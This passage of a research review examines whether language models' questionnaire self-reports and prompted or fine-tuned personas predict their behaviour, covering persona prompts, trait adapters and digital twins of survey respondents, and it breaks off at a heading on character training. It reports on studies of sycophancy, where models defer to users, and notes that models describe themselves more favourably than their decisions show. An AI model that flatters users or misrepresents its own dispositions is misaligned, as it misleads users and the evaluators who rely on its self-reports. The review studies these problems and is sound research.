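A correlation within one conversation can arise in two ways. Kocielnik and colleagues call the first context priming. The questionnaire, which describes a policy, and the model's answers are still in the context when the task begins, and they influence what the model does next. The researchers found that models asked to rate a policy tend to adopt it. A model that has just rated deferring to others is then more likely to defer, which produces a correlation even if the model had no prior tendency either way.

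The other possibility is that some lasting state of the model shapes both its answers and its behaviour. Testing behaviour in a separate conversation from the questionnaire helps to distinguish this common cause from priming, because only the common cause should still have an effect when the questionnaire is not in the model's context.

For sycophancy, the link between the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour seems to come from priming. The correlation fell from .47 with the questionnaire in view to −.07 without it, mainly because the models' deference changed far more than their answers about it. In Qwen3-235B, deference in one set-up correlated at −.96 with deference in the other, so the conditions that made it defer more with the questionnaire in view tended to make it defer less without it. A safety test that asked this model about sycophancy and then measured it in the same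 chat would have been badly misleading.

Honesty looks more like a common cause, since most of its correlation remained. The researchers treat this as provisional because they could not cleanly control for a model's general style of answering. That control was difficult because the two honesty policies, keeping confidence accurate and keeping it stable, are not opposites.

With results pooled over tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3-235B, which had come closest to the human pattern in the earlier study, dropped from .72 to −.14, so doing well in one set-up did not reliably predict doing well in another.

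Personas made none of the other nine models coherent. The sycophancy correlation rose only to .09, the honesty correlation fell to .38, and the two coherent models became less coherent. Forgetting cannot explain these results, because both conversations included the persona description. Personas did make self-reports more repeatable in three quarters of the model-task combinations.

One weakness in this part of the design is that the researchers chose the 30 characters to differ in occupation, background and personality, but not in deference or appetite for risk. In half of the combinations, self-reports varied no more across the personas than across the grid. Characters chosen to range from stubborn to compliant would have been a better test of whether prompted sycophancy is coherent.

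The separate conversations still shared a system prompt and sampling settings, so the "common cause" of a correlation that survives may be the shared prompt rather than the model's weights. The weights were the same in all 54 runs, so they cannot explain differences among them. In a population of adapters, each adapter is present in all of its own conversations and differs from the others, so it could, but need not, be a common cause of such differences.

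### Prompts that do change decisions

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, October 2026) is the clearest counterexample to the idea that persona prompts change only how a model talks. The study simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and one agent chaired the meeting and made the final decision. It varied only the prompts of the chair and its deputy, and kept the medical reports and risk assessments word for word the same.

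The researchers wrote each persona twice. One version gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly and dismissing objections. The other described only traits and motives. The avoidant chair, for example, was anxious by temperament and thought first about who would be blamed if things went wrong. The trait version did not mention treatment, tests or the patient's family.

Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. With rules, an autocratic chair did so in 93% of runs and an avoidant chair in 2%. With traits alone, the figures were 77.5% and 15%. Traits alone therefore produced 57% of the autocratic chair's change from the no-persona rate and 76% of the avoidant chair's, although the trait descriptions never mentioned these decisions.

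Other behaviours did not follow from the traits:

| Behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair leaves warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic chair includes a backup plan | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair involves the family in deciding | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

The trait prompt described the autocratic chair as tending to stop weighing evidence once it has a view, yet this chair overlooked no more warning signs than the neutral one. Bai and colleagues note that each of the behaviours that did not appear would break a norm of good clinical practice, and suggest that safety training may have blocked them. If so, a persona can easily change which acceptable option a model chooses, such as operating now or ordering more tests, but is less able to make it choose an unacceptable one. The same idea might explain part of the sycophancy result,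 if developers have trained models not to give in to users, but nobody has tested this.

The main runs used only one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as the chair. The chair never filled in a questionnaire, so its decisions can't be compared with a self-report. But the experiment does show that trait words alone can shift choices substantially.

Prompts work better when they ask for a value directly than when they ask the model to play someone who holds it. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option expressed a different one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. When they told four models to pick the option that best fitted a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when they instead told the models to answer as a person who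 strongly holds that value.

Huang and colleagues call the drop "role-play resistance" and stress its worst case, a fall of 6.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Gemini's average drop was 3.9 points, the largest of the four models. So the models playing a character still chose that character's option about 85% of the time or more. The persona strongly affected choice, but this effect is easy to produce because the prompt names a value and one of the four options was written to express it.

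### How far behaviour falls short of the description

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, May 2026) puts self-ratings and decisions on a common scale. The researchers wrote short scenarios in which a person or model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra they would pay for something, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for the relevant trait, and the researchers adjusted the ratings to fit the distribution of human scores. They kept only the 11 scenarios in which people's responses correlated with their self-reports.

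They then told 14 models to play characters who were high (a target score of 4) or low (a target of 2) on a trait. In 12 of the 14, decisions were further from the target than self-ratings were. DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-ratings missed the target by 0.12 points on average, and its decisions missed by 0.55. For GPT-4o the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.49.

The same numbers show that decisions did move. Suppose a model's decisions score a when it plays the high character and b when it plays the low one. Its average distance from the two targets is

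½(|4 − a| + |2 − b|) ≥ 1 − (a − b)/2.

If the persona had no effect, a and b would be equal and the distance would be at least 1. All 14 models had distances below 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro's distance of 0.55 implies that its high and low characters differed by at least 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The average distance does not show whether decisions fell short of the target or overshot it, but the persona affected them in either case.

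This result is more encouraging for prompting than the headline comparison. However, GPT-5.4 scored the written explanation together with the number, and a model playing an anxious character can easily write an anxious explanation for an ordinary choice. Part of the shift in scores may therefore come from the explanations rather than the choices.

Yang and colleagues also had the model state its personality, say which traits the situation involved, and plan how to act consistently before making a decision. This reduced the mismatch between self-ratings and decisions in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average, although each model had only one paired run. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding the model of its persona achieved about four fifths of the same reduction. Persona prompts thus seem to fail partly because the model does not apply the description at the right moment, so a bare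 prompt is a weak baseline for judging a trained trait.

These experiments suggest that a persona has more effect when its description bears more directly on the choice. Naming the value that one option expresses usually gets the model to choose that option. Describing how a character makes decisions changes the model's decisions about timing and testing. Calling a character agreeable and compassionate barely affects whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma, perhaps because it is not obvious what an agreeable person should do there. This ordering is a conjecture, because the studies used different models and measures. An experiment that varied only the wording could test it.

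### Personas in conversation

A persona that works for one decision may still fail in a longer exchange. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave agents a demographic background and sometimes a stance on a topic such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. They surveyed each agent alone about its preference on the topic and its openness to persuasion. They then paired the agents for a discussion, and another model scored each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

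The simple predictions mostly held. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement was 3.76 between agents with the same preference and 1.90 between agents at opposite ends of the scale. Five of nine models showed this pattern, and in seven of nine, agents agreed more when they were more open.

The more detailed predictions failed. Pairs of Gemma agents who both liked something scored 4.8 for agreement, while pairs who both disliked it scored only 2.6. Telling two opposed agents to take a firm stance made them agree slightly more. Among the most strongly opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most. At most one of the nine models passed each detailed test.

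Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents are not behaviourally coherent. A drift towards agreement, regardless of persona, would explain much of the pattern and is consistent with other researchers' findings of sycophancy in chat models. But the models were small (0.6 to 12 billion parameters). The predictions also came from theories of human discussion, not from people doing the same task, so pairs of people might fail some of these tests too. One test required the topic to make no detectable difference once preferences matched, which is a strict standard for a discussion of taxes.

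### Stability over repeated and longer conversations

Models given a persona appear to describe themselves consistently across repeated tests. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, using three wordings of each prompt and 50 runs of each combination. In every run, the model described a typical working day and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models also rated the descriptions without seeing the persona prompts, and five psychologists who rated a sample of 20 descriptions largely agreed with the models' ratings.

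Self-reports averaged 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports and 90% in the outside ratings. Without a persona, the models gave themselves a middling 14.7, but the raters found few symptoms in their descriptions and scored them at 2.2.

In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple follow-up questions. Self-reports for the high persona hardly changed, from 28.2 at turn 6 to 28.4 at turn 18, while the outside ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations (using the standard deviation at turn 6). GPT 5.1's ratings fell by 5.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 1.6.

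The character may have faded while the model went on claiming it, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer other explanations as well. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave symptoms less chance to show, the bland partner may have given the model little to react to, and raters may judge a long text differently from a short one. Describing a working day is also closer to self-description than to behaviour, since the models never had to do any work while distracted.

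Other evidence suggests that self-reports are much less stable. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, 2025) collected more than two million responses from 25 open models and found that changing only the order of the questions could shift personality scores considerably. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Including the conversation history sometimes increased the variability, though one might expect it to keep a character consistent.

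The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7.5% of the range, and the high-ADHD persona's standard deviation of 2.6 points out of 36 is about 7%. The noise is therefore of similar size, though the studies varied different things and the figures are only roughly comparable. Noise of this size looks negligible when personas are 28 points apart, but serious when comparing models that all answer as helpful assistants and differ only slightly. Adapters trained on different people's data may well differ only slightly too, in which case changing the question order could shift scores by more than the adapters differ.

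Stability across runs can also be misleading, as Bai and colleagues' simulated hospital shows. Without a persona, three runs of the same case all led to the same decision in 50% of cases. With a chair following rules, this rose to 85% for an autocratic persona and 90% for an avoidant one. But if a chair nearly always chooses to operate, its runs will often match by chance. Given how often each chair chose each option, all three runs would be expected to match by chance in 81% and 86% of cases, respectively. The personas made the chair's choices more extreme, but there was no sign that they made its decisions on individual cases more reliable.

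### The comparison with people

People do not follow their self-descriptions closely either, and the few studies that tested both people and models do not consistently find that people follow theirs more closely. In Huang and colleagues' study, ten models and 47 people filled in a questionnaire about the ten values and then answered the advice questions. The correlation between stated and chosen values was .32 for the models and .41 for the people.

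The researchers computed these two figures across the ten values, so the figures measure whether the values that a group rates highly are also the ones it tends to choose. They don't measure whether individuals who rate a value highly choose it more often. With only ten points, the usual 95% intervals would run from about −.39 to .79 for the models and from −.30 to .83 for the people, which is too wide to tell which group's figure is higher.

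Without a persona, the ten models made nearly identical choices, so the correlation across individuals would have been impossible to interpret for them. Every pair of models correlated at .99 or more on how often they chose each value. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98, although some of that spread is noise because each person answered only about 107 questions.

*ActTraitBench* gives a more direct comparison. Its measure of mismatch for one run is the average squared difference between the self-report K and the decision score D over the Big Five,

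G = ⅕ Σ(Kᵢ − Dᵢ)².

People averaged 0.445. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 0.283, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.505, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.834 and MiniMax M2.5 scored 2.170. Qwen3 1.7B had the lowest value, 0.189, mainly because it stayed near the middle of the scale on both measures. A model with almost no personality can therefore score better than people on this measure.

Most of the models described themselves as calmer than they acted. GLM-5, for example, rated its neuroticism at 1.08, close to the minimum, but its decisions scored 3.39. People's two scores differed by less than 0.1. Chat models seem to rate themselves too favourably, and averaging over repeated runs does not remove that kind of error.

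The evidence suggests that prompted personas change self-descriptions more reliably than decisions. For most of the 11 models Kocielnik and colleagues tested, self-reports also stop predicting behaviour once the two are in separate conversations. This does not show that language models lack a coherence that people have. The human correlation of .20 between a broad trait and a single act is low, but a correlation of −.07 for a question about the exact behaviour is even lower.

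### What instruction tuning changed

Han and colleagues compared six base models, trained only to continue text, with versions of them that developers had trained further to act as assistants. The assistants' self-ratings were higher for openness and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism. Their answers also varied less from run to run, by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, though there was no clear change in variability for agreeableness.

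The assistants' traits also correlated more as they do in people, where self-regulation goes with higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism. The base models showed the link with conscientiousness but no reliable link with neuroticism, while the assistants showed both strongly. A questionnaire alone would suggest that training had given these models a stable, human-like personality.

Some of this may be because a base model can continue a questionnaire in the voice of any respondent, so its answers should vary. Training it to speak as one assistant would make its answers more consistent even if it changed nothing else.

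The assistants' steadier self-reports still predicted their behaviour poorly. Only the assistants did the behavioural tasks, so the study can't show whether training also made behaviour steadier or brought it closer to the self-reports. Developers had not trained these models towards a chosen trait, though, and training on the words or choices of people with known traits could give different results.

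## Fine-tuning on human text and answers

Some collections of writing include the writers' scores on a personality questionnaire. A researcher can fine-tune a model on essays by people who scored high on agreeableness, for example, and test whether the model becomes agreeable. Other researchers try to imitate particular people by training a model on the answers those people gave in surveys and experiments. Most of this work evaluates the model's questionnaire answers or generated text, so it provides more evidence about self-report than about behaviour.

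### Essays with personality labels

In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-3.5, on 2,467 unguided personal essays. Each essay is labelled high or low on each Big Five trait, which allows 32 profiles. They trained LoRA adapters on the open models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO, a preference method that needs no frozen copy of the model. The rejected essay in each preference pair came from a writer with a different profile.

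At test time, a model wrote an essay as a person with a given profile and then answered a Big Five questionnaire. A profile counted as recovered only if all five trait scores fell on the correct side of the midpoint. Random guessing would recover one profile in 32, or 3.1%. The fine-tuned models recovered zero to two profiles in the main comparison. Adding half of the questionnaire's own items to the training data, with suitable answers, did not raise the maximum above two.

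Gemma 7B had the best result in the main comparison, getting three of 32 profiles right before any fine-tuning. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B also got three right, both with and without fine-tuning. A model guessing at random would get three or more right about 8% of the time, so a few such scores are unsurprising among dozens of versions.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that got each of the five traits right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole profile right only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At 80% per trait, it would get the whole profile right 33% of the time. Rajput and colleagues use this gap between per-trait and whole-profile accuracy to criticise earlier studies that report success one trait at a time. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 got four traits right but labelled a student an extravert because the student's essay mentioned a great night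 out, although most of the essay was about living at home and hardly being able to go out.

The low scores are harder to interpret because the test prompt names the target profile on all five traits, with wording such as "as if you are positive in openness". The adapter has therefore learned to write in any of 32 personality profiles on request rather than to hold one, and the test applies to the base model, adapter and persona prompt together. A model that followed the instruction should have done well without training, yet the untuned models failed too.

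The models may have failed because of the test itself. The prompt sets five traits at once, uses odd phrases such as "positive in neuroticism", and in the main format makes 1 mean "very much like me", the reverse of the usual order. Rajput and colleagues conclude that unguided essays lack the cues needed to convey a personality. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it, because models fail it even when the prompt gives them the profile.

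Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave GPT-4 and three open models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. When the prompt gave the person's trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 was better than the open models at turning the scores into consistent answers.

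More positively, Rajput and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the variance of questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%, which they interpret as greater stability. But this was the variance across the 32 profiles. On an item about sociability, a model that played its characters perfectly would answer 5 for the 16 extraverts and 1 for the 16 introverts, giving a variance of 4, while a model whose answers did not depend on the profile would give a variance of 0. Less variance may therefore mean that the characters have become harder to tell apart. Random sampling cannot explain the fall, because the software always chose the most probable token.

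The same data contain some sign of real stability. Across three answer formats, GPT-3.5's variance ranged from 1.52 to 1.81 before training on the essays and from 1.23 to 1.30 afterwards. The variances of two of the other three models also became more similar across formats. But similar variances don't guarantee similar answers, and the study did not test whether the profiles had converged.

### Dialogues shaped by human posts

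Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted training data that looked more like conversation. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts that had Big Five scores attached, and fine-tuned five small models, one for each trait, to complete a post in the style of a high or low scorer. These models then influenced a larger Llama 3 model as it wrote replies in 10,000 invented social situations. At each step, the software combined the two models' scores for every possible next token:

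z = z_large + 0.5 z_small.

This produced 100,000 short dialogues. Human writing shaped them, but a machine wrote every reply. Li and colleagues trained adapters on the dialogues and, like Rajput and colleagues, named the trait in the test prompt. The table shows average questionnaire scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the 70-billion-parameter model when it played high and low scorers.

| Model and prompt | High | Low |
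|---|---|---|
| Untuned, one line naming the trait | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Untuned, list of matching adjectives | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Untuned, ten example dialogues | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, trait named | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ten example dialogues | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Training did slightly better than the one-line prompt, but no better than the adjectives. Li and colleagues leave the adjectives out of their main comparison because many also appear in the questionnaire. This is reasonable, since a model can match words without having a trait.

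In the last row, the prompt gives example dialogues without naming the trait, and the fine-tuned model scored almost the same as the untuned one. Its extreme scores thus seem to depend on the trait's name being in the prompt, so they are poor evidence of a disposition in the weights.

The researchers also tested whether the traits correlated with one another as they do in people. They compared each method's table of trait correlations with one from 619,000 human respondents, using the distance

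√Σ(model correlation − human correlation)².

The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for supervised fine-tuning. This corresponds to a typical error across the 20 off-diagonal entries of 0.47 for prompting and 0.35 for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning did better, but its error is still large for quantities that range from −1 to 1.

DPO produced the clearest traits in dialogue, although a different method gave the most human-like questionnaire answers. A classifier judged which trait the models showed when they replied in new social situations. On this test, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as prompting.

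Li and colleagues also ran reasoning tests, which come closer to held-out behavioural tasks because the training dialogues were about social situations, not mathematics or common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the 70-billion-parameter model played a high scorer and then a low scorer. With no trait assigned, the untuned model scored 80.6% on the mathematics problems and 58.6% on the questions about misconceptions.

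| Trait and test | Prompt only, high / low | Supervised fine-tuning, high / low | DPO, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, school mathematics | 73.5 / 32.6 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 90.2 / 80.6 |
| Neuroticism, school mathematics | 26.0 / 89.4 | 76.0 / 87.3 | 15.2 / 91.0 |
| Conscientiousness, misconceptions | 55.9 / 45.2 | 55.6 / 50.8 | 64.6 / 38.5 |
| Neuroticism, misconceptions | 48.9 / 58.6 | 52.4 / 56.7 | 43.0 / 65.8 |

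Naming a trait had a clear effect on performance in tasks unrelated to personality, and a prompt alone had a larger effect than supervised fine-tuning. The differences were in the direction that Li and colleagues expected from research on people. But the model failed 85% of school mathematics problems when playing an anxious character, which is more than anxious people fail. It may have written about the character's worries instead of giving a number. That is less likely on the misconception questions, which are multiple choice, and DPO still produced a gap of 26 points for conscientiousness on those.

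These scores show that a persona can affect competence, but they don't measure the trait. A test of conscientiousness would measure whether the model checks its work or finishes a tedious job.

### An adapter with trait scores as input

*PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) specifies traits with numbers rather than naming them in the prompt. Its adapter takes one number for each Big Five trait and learns how much each number should contribute at every layer of the model. For Gemma 2B, the adapter adds 55,296 parameters, less than 0.1% of the total. An input of (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) specifies a writer who is average on four traits and three standard deviations above average on extraversion.

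The researchers trained the adapter on social media and blog posts to predict the next word from the earlier words and the trait scores. When given "I like to" and an extraversion score of +3, the adapted model wrote about partying and drinking with friends. At −3, it wrote about reading and computer games.

Two psychologists read sets of five texts and sorted them into low, neutral and high levels of a trait. They were right 87.3% of the time, and 91.0% when each text began with "I like to", compared with 33.3% for guessing. A change inside the model can therefore produce recognisable trait language without any description of the trait in the context. However, a user still has to specify the trait by setting the five numbers for each run. One adapter covers every profile, so each individual corresponds to one setting of the same adapter.

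The settings in this test were extreme, since only about one person in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above the mean in a normal distribution. Another program had estimated the trait scores in the training data from the same text, so the adapter learned which words go with a high estimated score, not necessarily what high scorers are like.

The same issue may affect *BIG5-CHAT*, which took its posts from earlier work by Vu and colleagues. A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on those posts predicted the trait levels of unseen posts with 93.8% accuracy. Rajput and colleagues report that simple word-counting methods usually reach 60% to 80% on a single trait. The higher accuracy would be easier to explain if a program had also assigned these trait labels from the text.

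"I like to party" is close to a questionnaire answer, so the sorting test shows that text can convey a trait. A model that counts as extraverted by this measure might still avoid company in a game that offered the choice.

### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Language models that play therapy patients are often "cured" after a few kind words, and models that play students give up their stated way of learning when the teacher prefers another. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models directly for consistency so that simulated patients, students and chat partners would stay in character.

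They defined three measures of consistency, using a larger language model as judge. J(a, b) is 1 if the judge finds texts a and b consistent and 0 otherwise, P is the persona prompt, and r₁ to r_T are the character's lines. The first two measures are

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ),

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), taken over all earlier lines i < t.

Prompt-to-line is the share of lines that fit the persona. Line-to-line is the share of later lines that don't contradict anything the character said before. For the third measure, the judge uses the conversation so far to infer answers to questions about the persona, then checks those answers against the prompt.

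The measures can differ widely. In open conversation, an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never contradicted itself (.99 on line-to-line), but more than a third of its lines did not fit the character in the prompt (.62 on prompt-to-line).

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the prompt-to-line score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded replies more likely. The score rose from its level before training by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. Supervised fine-tuning and an offline preference method scored lower on all three. The improvement lasted in longer conversations of up to 60 turns, and people who rated ten of the dialogues also found them more consistent.

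Consistency in dialogue is partly consistency in behaviour. A simulated student who keeps asking for worked examples while the teacher lectures is resisting pressure, much as a model does when it keeps its answer to a moral dilemma after being pushed to change it. A simulated patient who stays depressed for 60 turns also shows a persistence that many prompted personas lack.

However, the reward only compares each line with the persona description, so a model can earn it by restating the description in new words. The main test used the same kind of score as the training, and the persona stayed in the prompt throughout. The study did not test whether a character's self-report predicts its choices in a separate session. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may penalise reasonable change, such as a patient gradually getting better.

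Because the training covered many personas, the adapted model learned to follow whichever persona the prompt describes. It did not acquire the traits of any one persona in its weights. The training could still be useful, since a persona prompt might affect behaviour more after it than before.

In *Elder-Sim*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit for simulated elderly patients. They trained one adapter on 19,717 examples derived from a Chinese survey of older people, and kept each character's trait scores in the context. The version with the adapter had the highest internal consistency (.94) and test-retest stability (.96). But most of the gain in consistency came from adding a structured account of the character's beliefs and coping habits, which raised it from .70 to .89 without the adapter. The adapter's contribution is also uncertain because the paper lists its base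 model as having 7 billion parameters and the platform's default model as having 14 billion.

### Simulating particular people

A digital twin is a model that answers new questions as a particular person would. Usually, every twin has the same weights and the person's details go into the prompt. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) supplies these details for 2,058 Americans, who answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking and economic preferences.

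Peng and colleagues used these records in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) to predict what the same people would answer in 19 new studies. They scored each prediction as

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / width of the scale,

so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores .83. Twins with the full record averaged .748. Twins with only demographic details averaged .746, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and twins with no personal information still reached .734.

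The average correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question was .197 with the full record, which is low but markedly higher than with demographics alone. The record helped to tell people apart, although this hardly showed in accuracy.

### The average answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain the discrepancy by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

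The item mean is the average human answer to a question. The person signal is how far above or below average someone's answers tend to be across all questions. The person-by-item signal is the remaining stable part of that person's answer to a given question, and noise is whatever would change if the person answered again.

Here is an invented example without noise. Three people rate how much they support recycling and a sugar tax, from 0 to 100.

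| Person | Recycling | Sugar tax | Person signal | Person-by-item signal (recycling, sugar tax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | +10 | 0, 0 |
| Ben | 90 | 10 | −10 | +20, −20 |
| Cho | 60 | 60 | 0 | −20, +20 |
| Item mean | 80 | 40 | | |

Ben's answer on the sugar tax is 40 − 10 − 20 = 10. A program that predicts 80 on recycling and 40 on the tax for everybody uses no information about Ana, Ben or Cho. Its predictions are still wrong by 16.7 points on average, which gives an accuracy of .83, and they correlate at .74 with the six answers because recycling is more popular than the tax. A researcher therefore has to subtract the item means before testing whether a twin resembles its person.

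Ahn and colleagues found that, on each of four public datasets, predicting the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model does not have, so it is better treated as a reference point than as a fair comparison. The result shows that high accuracy does not require any knowledge of the individual.

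After subtracting the item means, the researchers found that the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was 1.8% to 10.8%, depending on the dataset. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the figure rose from 0.1% without personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record.

Human inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. *Twin-2K-500* asked people some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations from the item means was stable. Of this, 54.8 percentage points came from how each person responded to particular items (the person-by-item signal), and 6.4 came from each person's general tendency across items. People's earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, while the language model recovered about 10%.

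A Big Five profile describes a person in general, so if most of what is stable about someone's answers is specific to the question, even a perfect profile would miss much of it. Personal records help more when they are relevant to the question. The model recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about the person's support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions, although the stable signal was about as large in both sets.

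The same pattern may explain why some prompted twins do much better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 withheld questions from the same survey. The best set-up, which put a person's raw answers into the prompt, reached a correlation of .59 with the real answers. The prompt included hundreds of earlier answers about work, family and daily life, so it probably contained answers to questions closely related to many of the test questions.

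### Training on people's own answers

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model how one answer relates to another, and therefore which people will give which answers, but so far it has mostly taught models other things.

In *Twin-2K-500*, GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned on 500 samples predicted answers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the untuned model with the person's record in the prompt. Accuracy is a poor test of how well a model captures an individual, so Ahn and colleagues measured the person-by-item signal in the fine-tuned mini model and in a larger GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers.

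| | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, person-by-item signal recovered (points) | 4.31 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, person-by-item signal recovered (points) | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1, spread of answers as a share of the human spread | 63% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1, correlation between model and human item means | .77 | .59 |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's answers vary almost as much as people's, but each twin's answers became less like those of the person it simulated. Comparing only the spread of answers would have made the population of twins seem more human-like.

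In a larger test, Ahn and colleagues evaluated Socrates, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on answers from 170 social science experiments, with 40 more held out. They compared it with an untuned GPT-4o mini on the squared correlation after subtracting item means. The supervised version of Socrates scored 7.6% on the training experiments and 0.7% on the held-out ones. GPT-4o mini scored 1.5% on the training experiments and 1.8% on the held-out ones, while a DPO version of Socrates scored 3.7% and 1.8%.

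Socrates therefore learned to tell people apart in the studies it was trained on, but this ability did not carry over to new studies. The untuned Qwen model would provide a cleaner comparison. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Socrates's developers found its overall distribution of answers on unseen studies to be about 13% closer to the human distribution than GPT-4o's. However, a model can match the distribution of answers in a population without accurately predicting each person's answers.

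Centaur was trained on choices instead of opinions, which makes it more relevant to behaviour. Its developers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the model predicts new participants' choices better than it did before fine-tuning and generalises to new tasks. This is good evidence that a model can learn regularities in human decisions through fine-tuning and apply them beyond the training tasks.

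Centaur may not recover what is distinctive about each participant, because a model can predict a new person better just by knowing how people usually play the game, which is another form of the item mean. Results on a successor dataset, Psych-201, also give some reason for caution about prompts. Adding a persona to an ordinary chat model did not improve predictions of individuals, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant made models less like people.

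Each of these models uses one set of weights for many people. The weights encode what the training population has in common, and only the prompt or the earlier choices can indicate who is answering. Training a separate adapter for each person would test more directly whether weights can hold an individual's traits. But each adapter would have much less data to learn from, since even a participant in *Twin-2K-500* gave only about 500 answers, and many of them would be close to the item mean.

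### Fidelity to a person and coherence of a model

A twin can be coherent without being faithful to the person it models. Suppose Ben is stingy, but his twin describes itself as generous and gives generously in every economic game. The twin's self-report matches its behaviour, even though it doesn't resemble Ben. If Ben instead calls himself generous but gives little, a faithful twin should do the same, so its self-report and behaviour would disagree.

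More coherence can mean less fidelity, because people's broad traits predict their single acts only weakly. Twins that follow their personality descriptions closely would act more consistently than the people they model. By contrast, twins that all give the mean answer to each item hardly differ from one another, which leaves almost no variation for a within-model correlation to measure.

Twins seem to reproduce self-descriptions better than choices. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an earlier project that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and scored them against how well participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The agents scored .80 on a Big Five questionnaire and .66 on economic games. The gap might reflect a weakness in the agents, but a life interview may also contain more information about someone's personality than about how they divide money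 with a stranger.

To test coherence rather than fidelity, a researcher would correlate the twins' self-reports with the twins' own choices, then do the same for the human participants. *Twin-2K-500* contains personality tests and economic tasks from the same participants, so the human correlation needs no new data.

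## Character training and trait adapters

Character training can give each character its own weights, unlike most of the methods in the previous section. Anthropic and other companies use it but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. Each individual is a base model with one persona's adapter. The conversation contains no description of the persona, so any character the model shows has to come from the adapter.

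### How Open Character Training works

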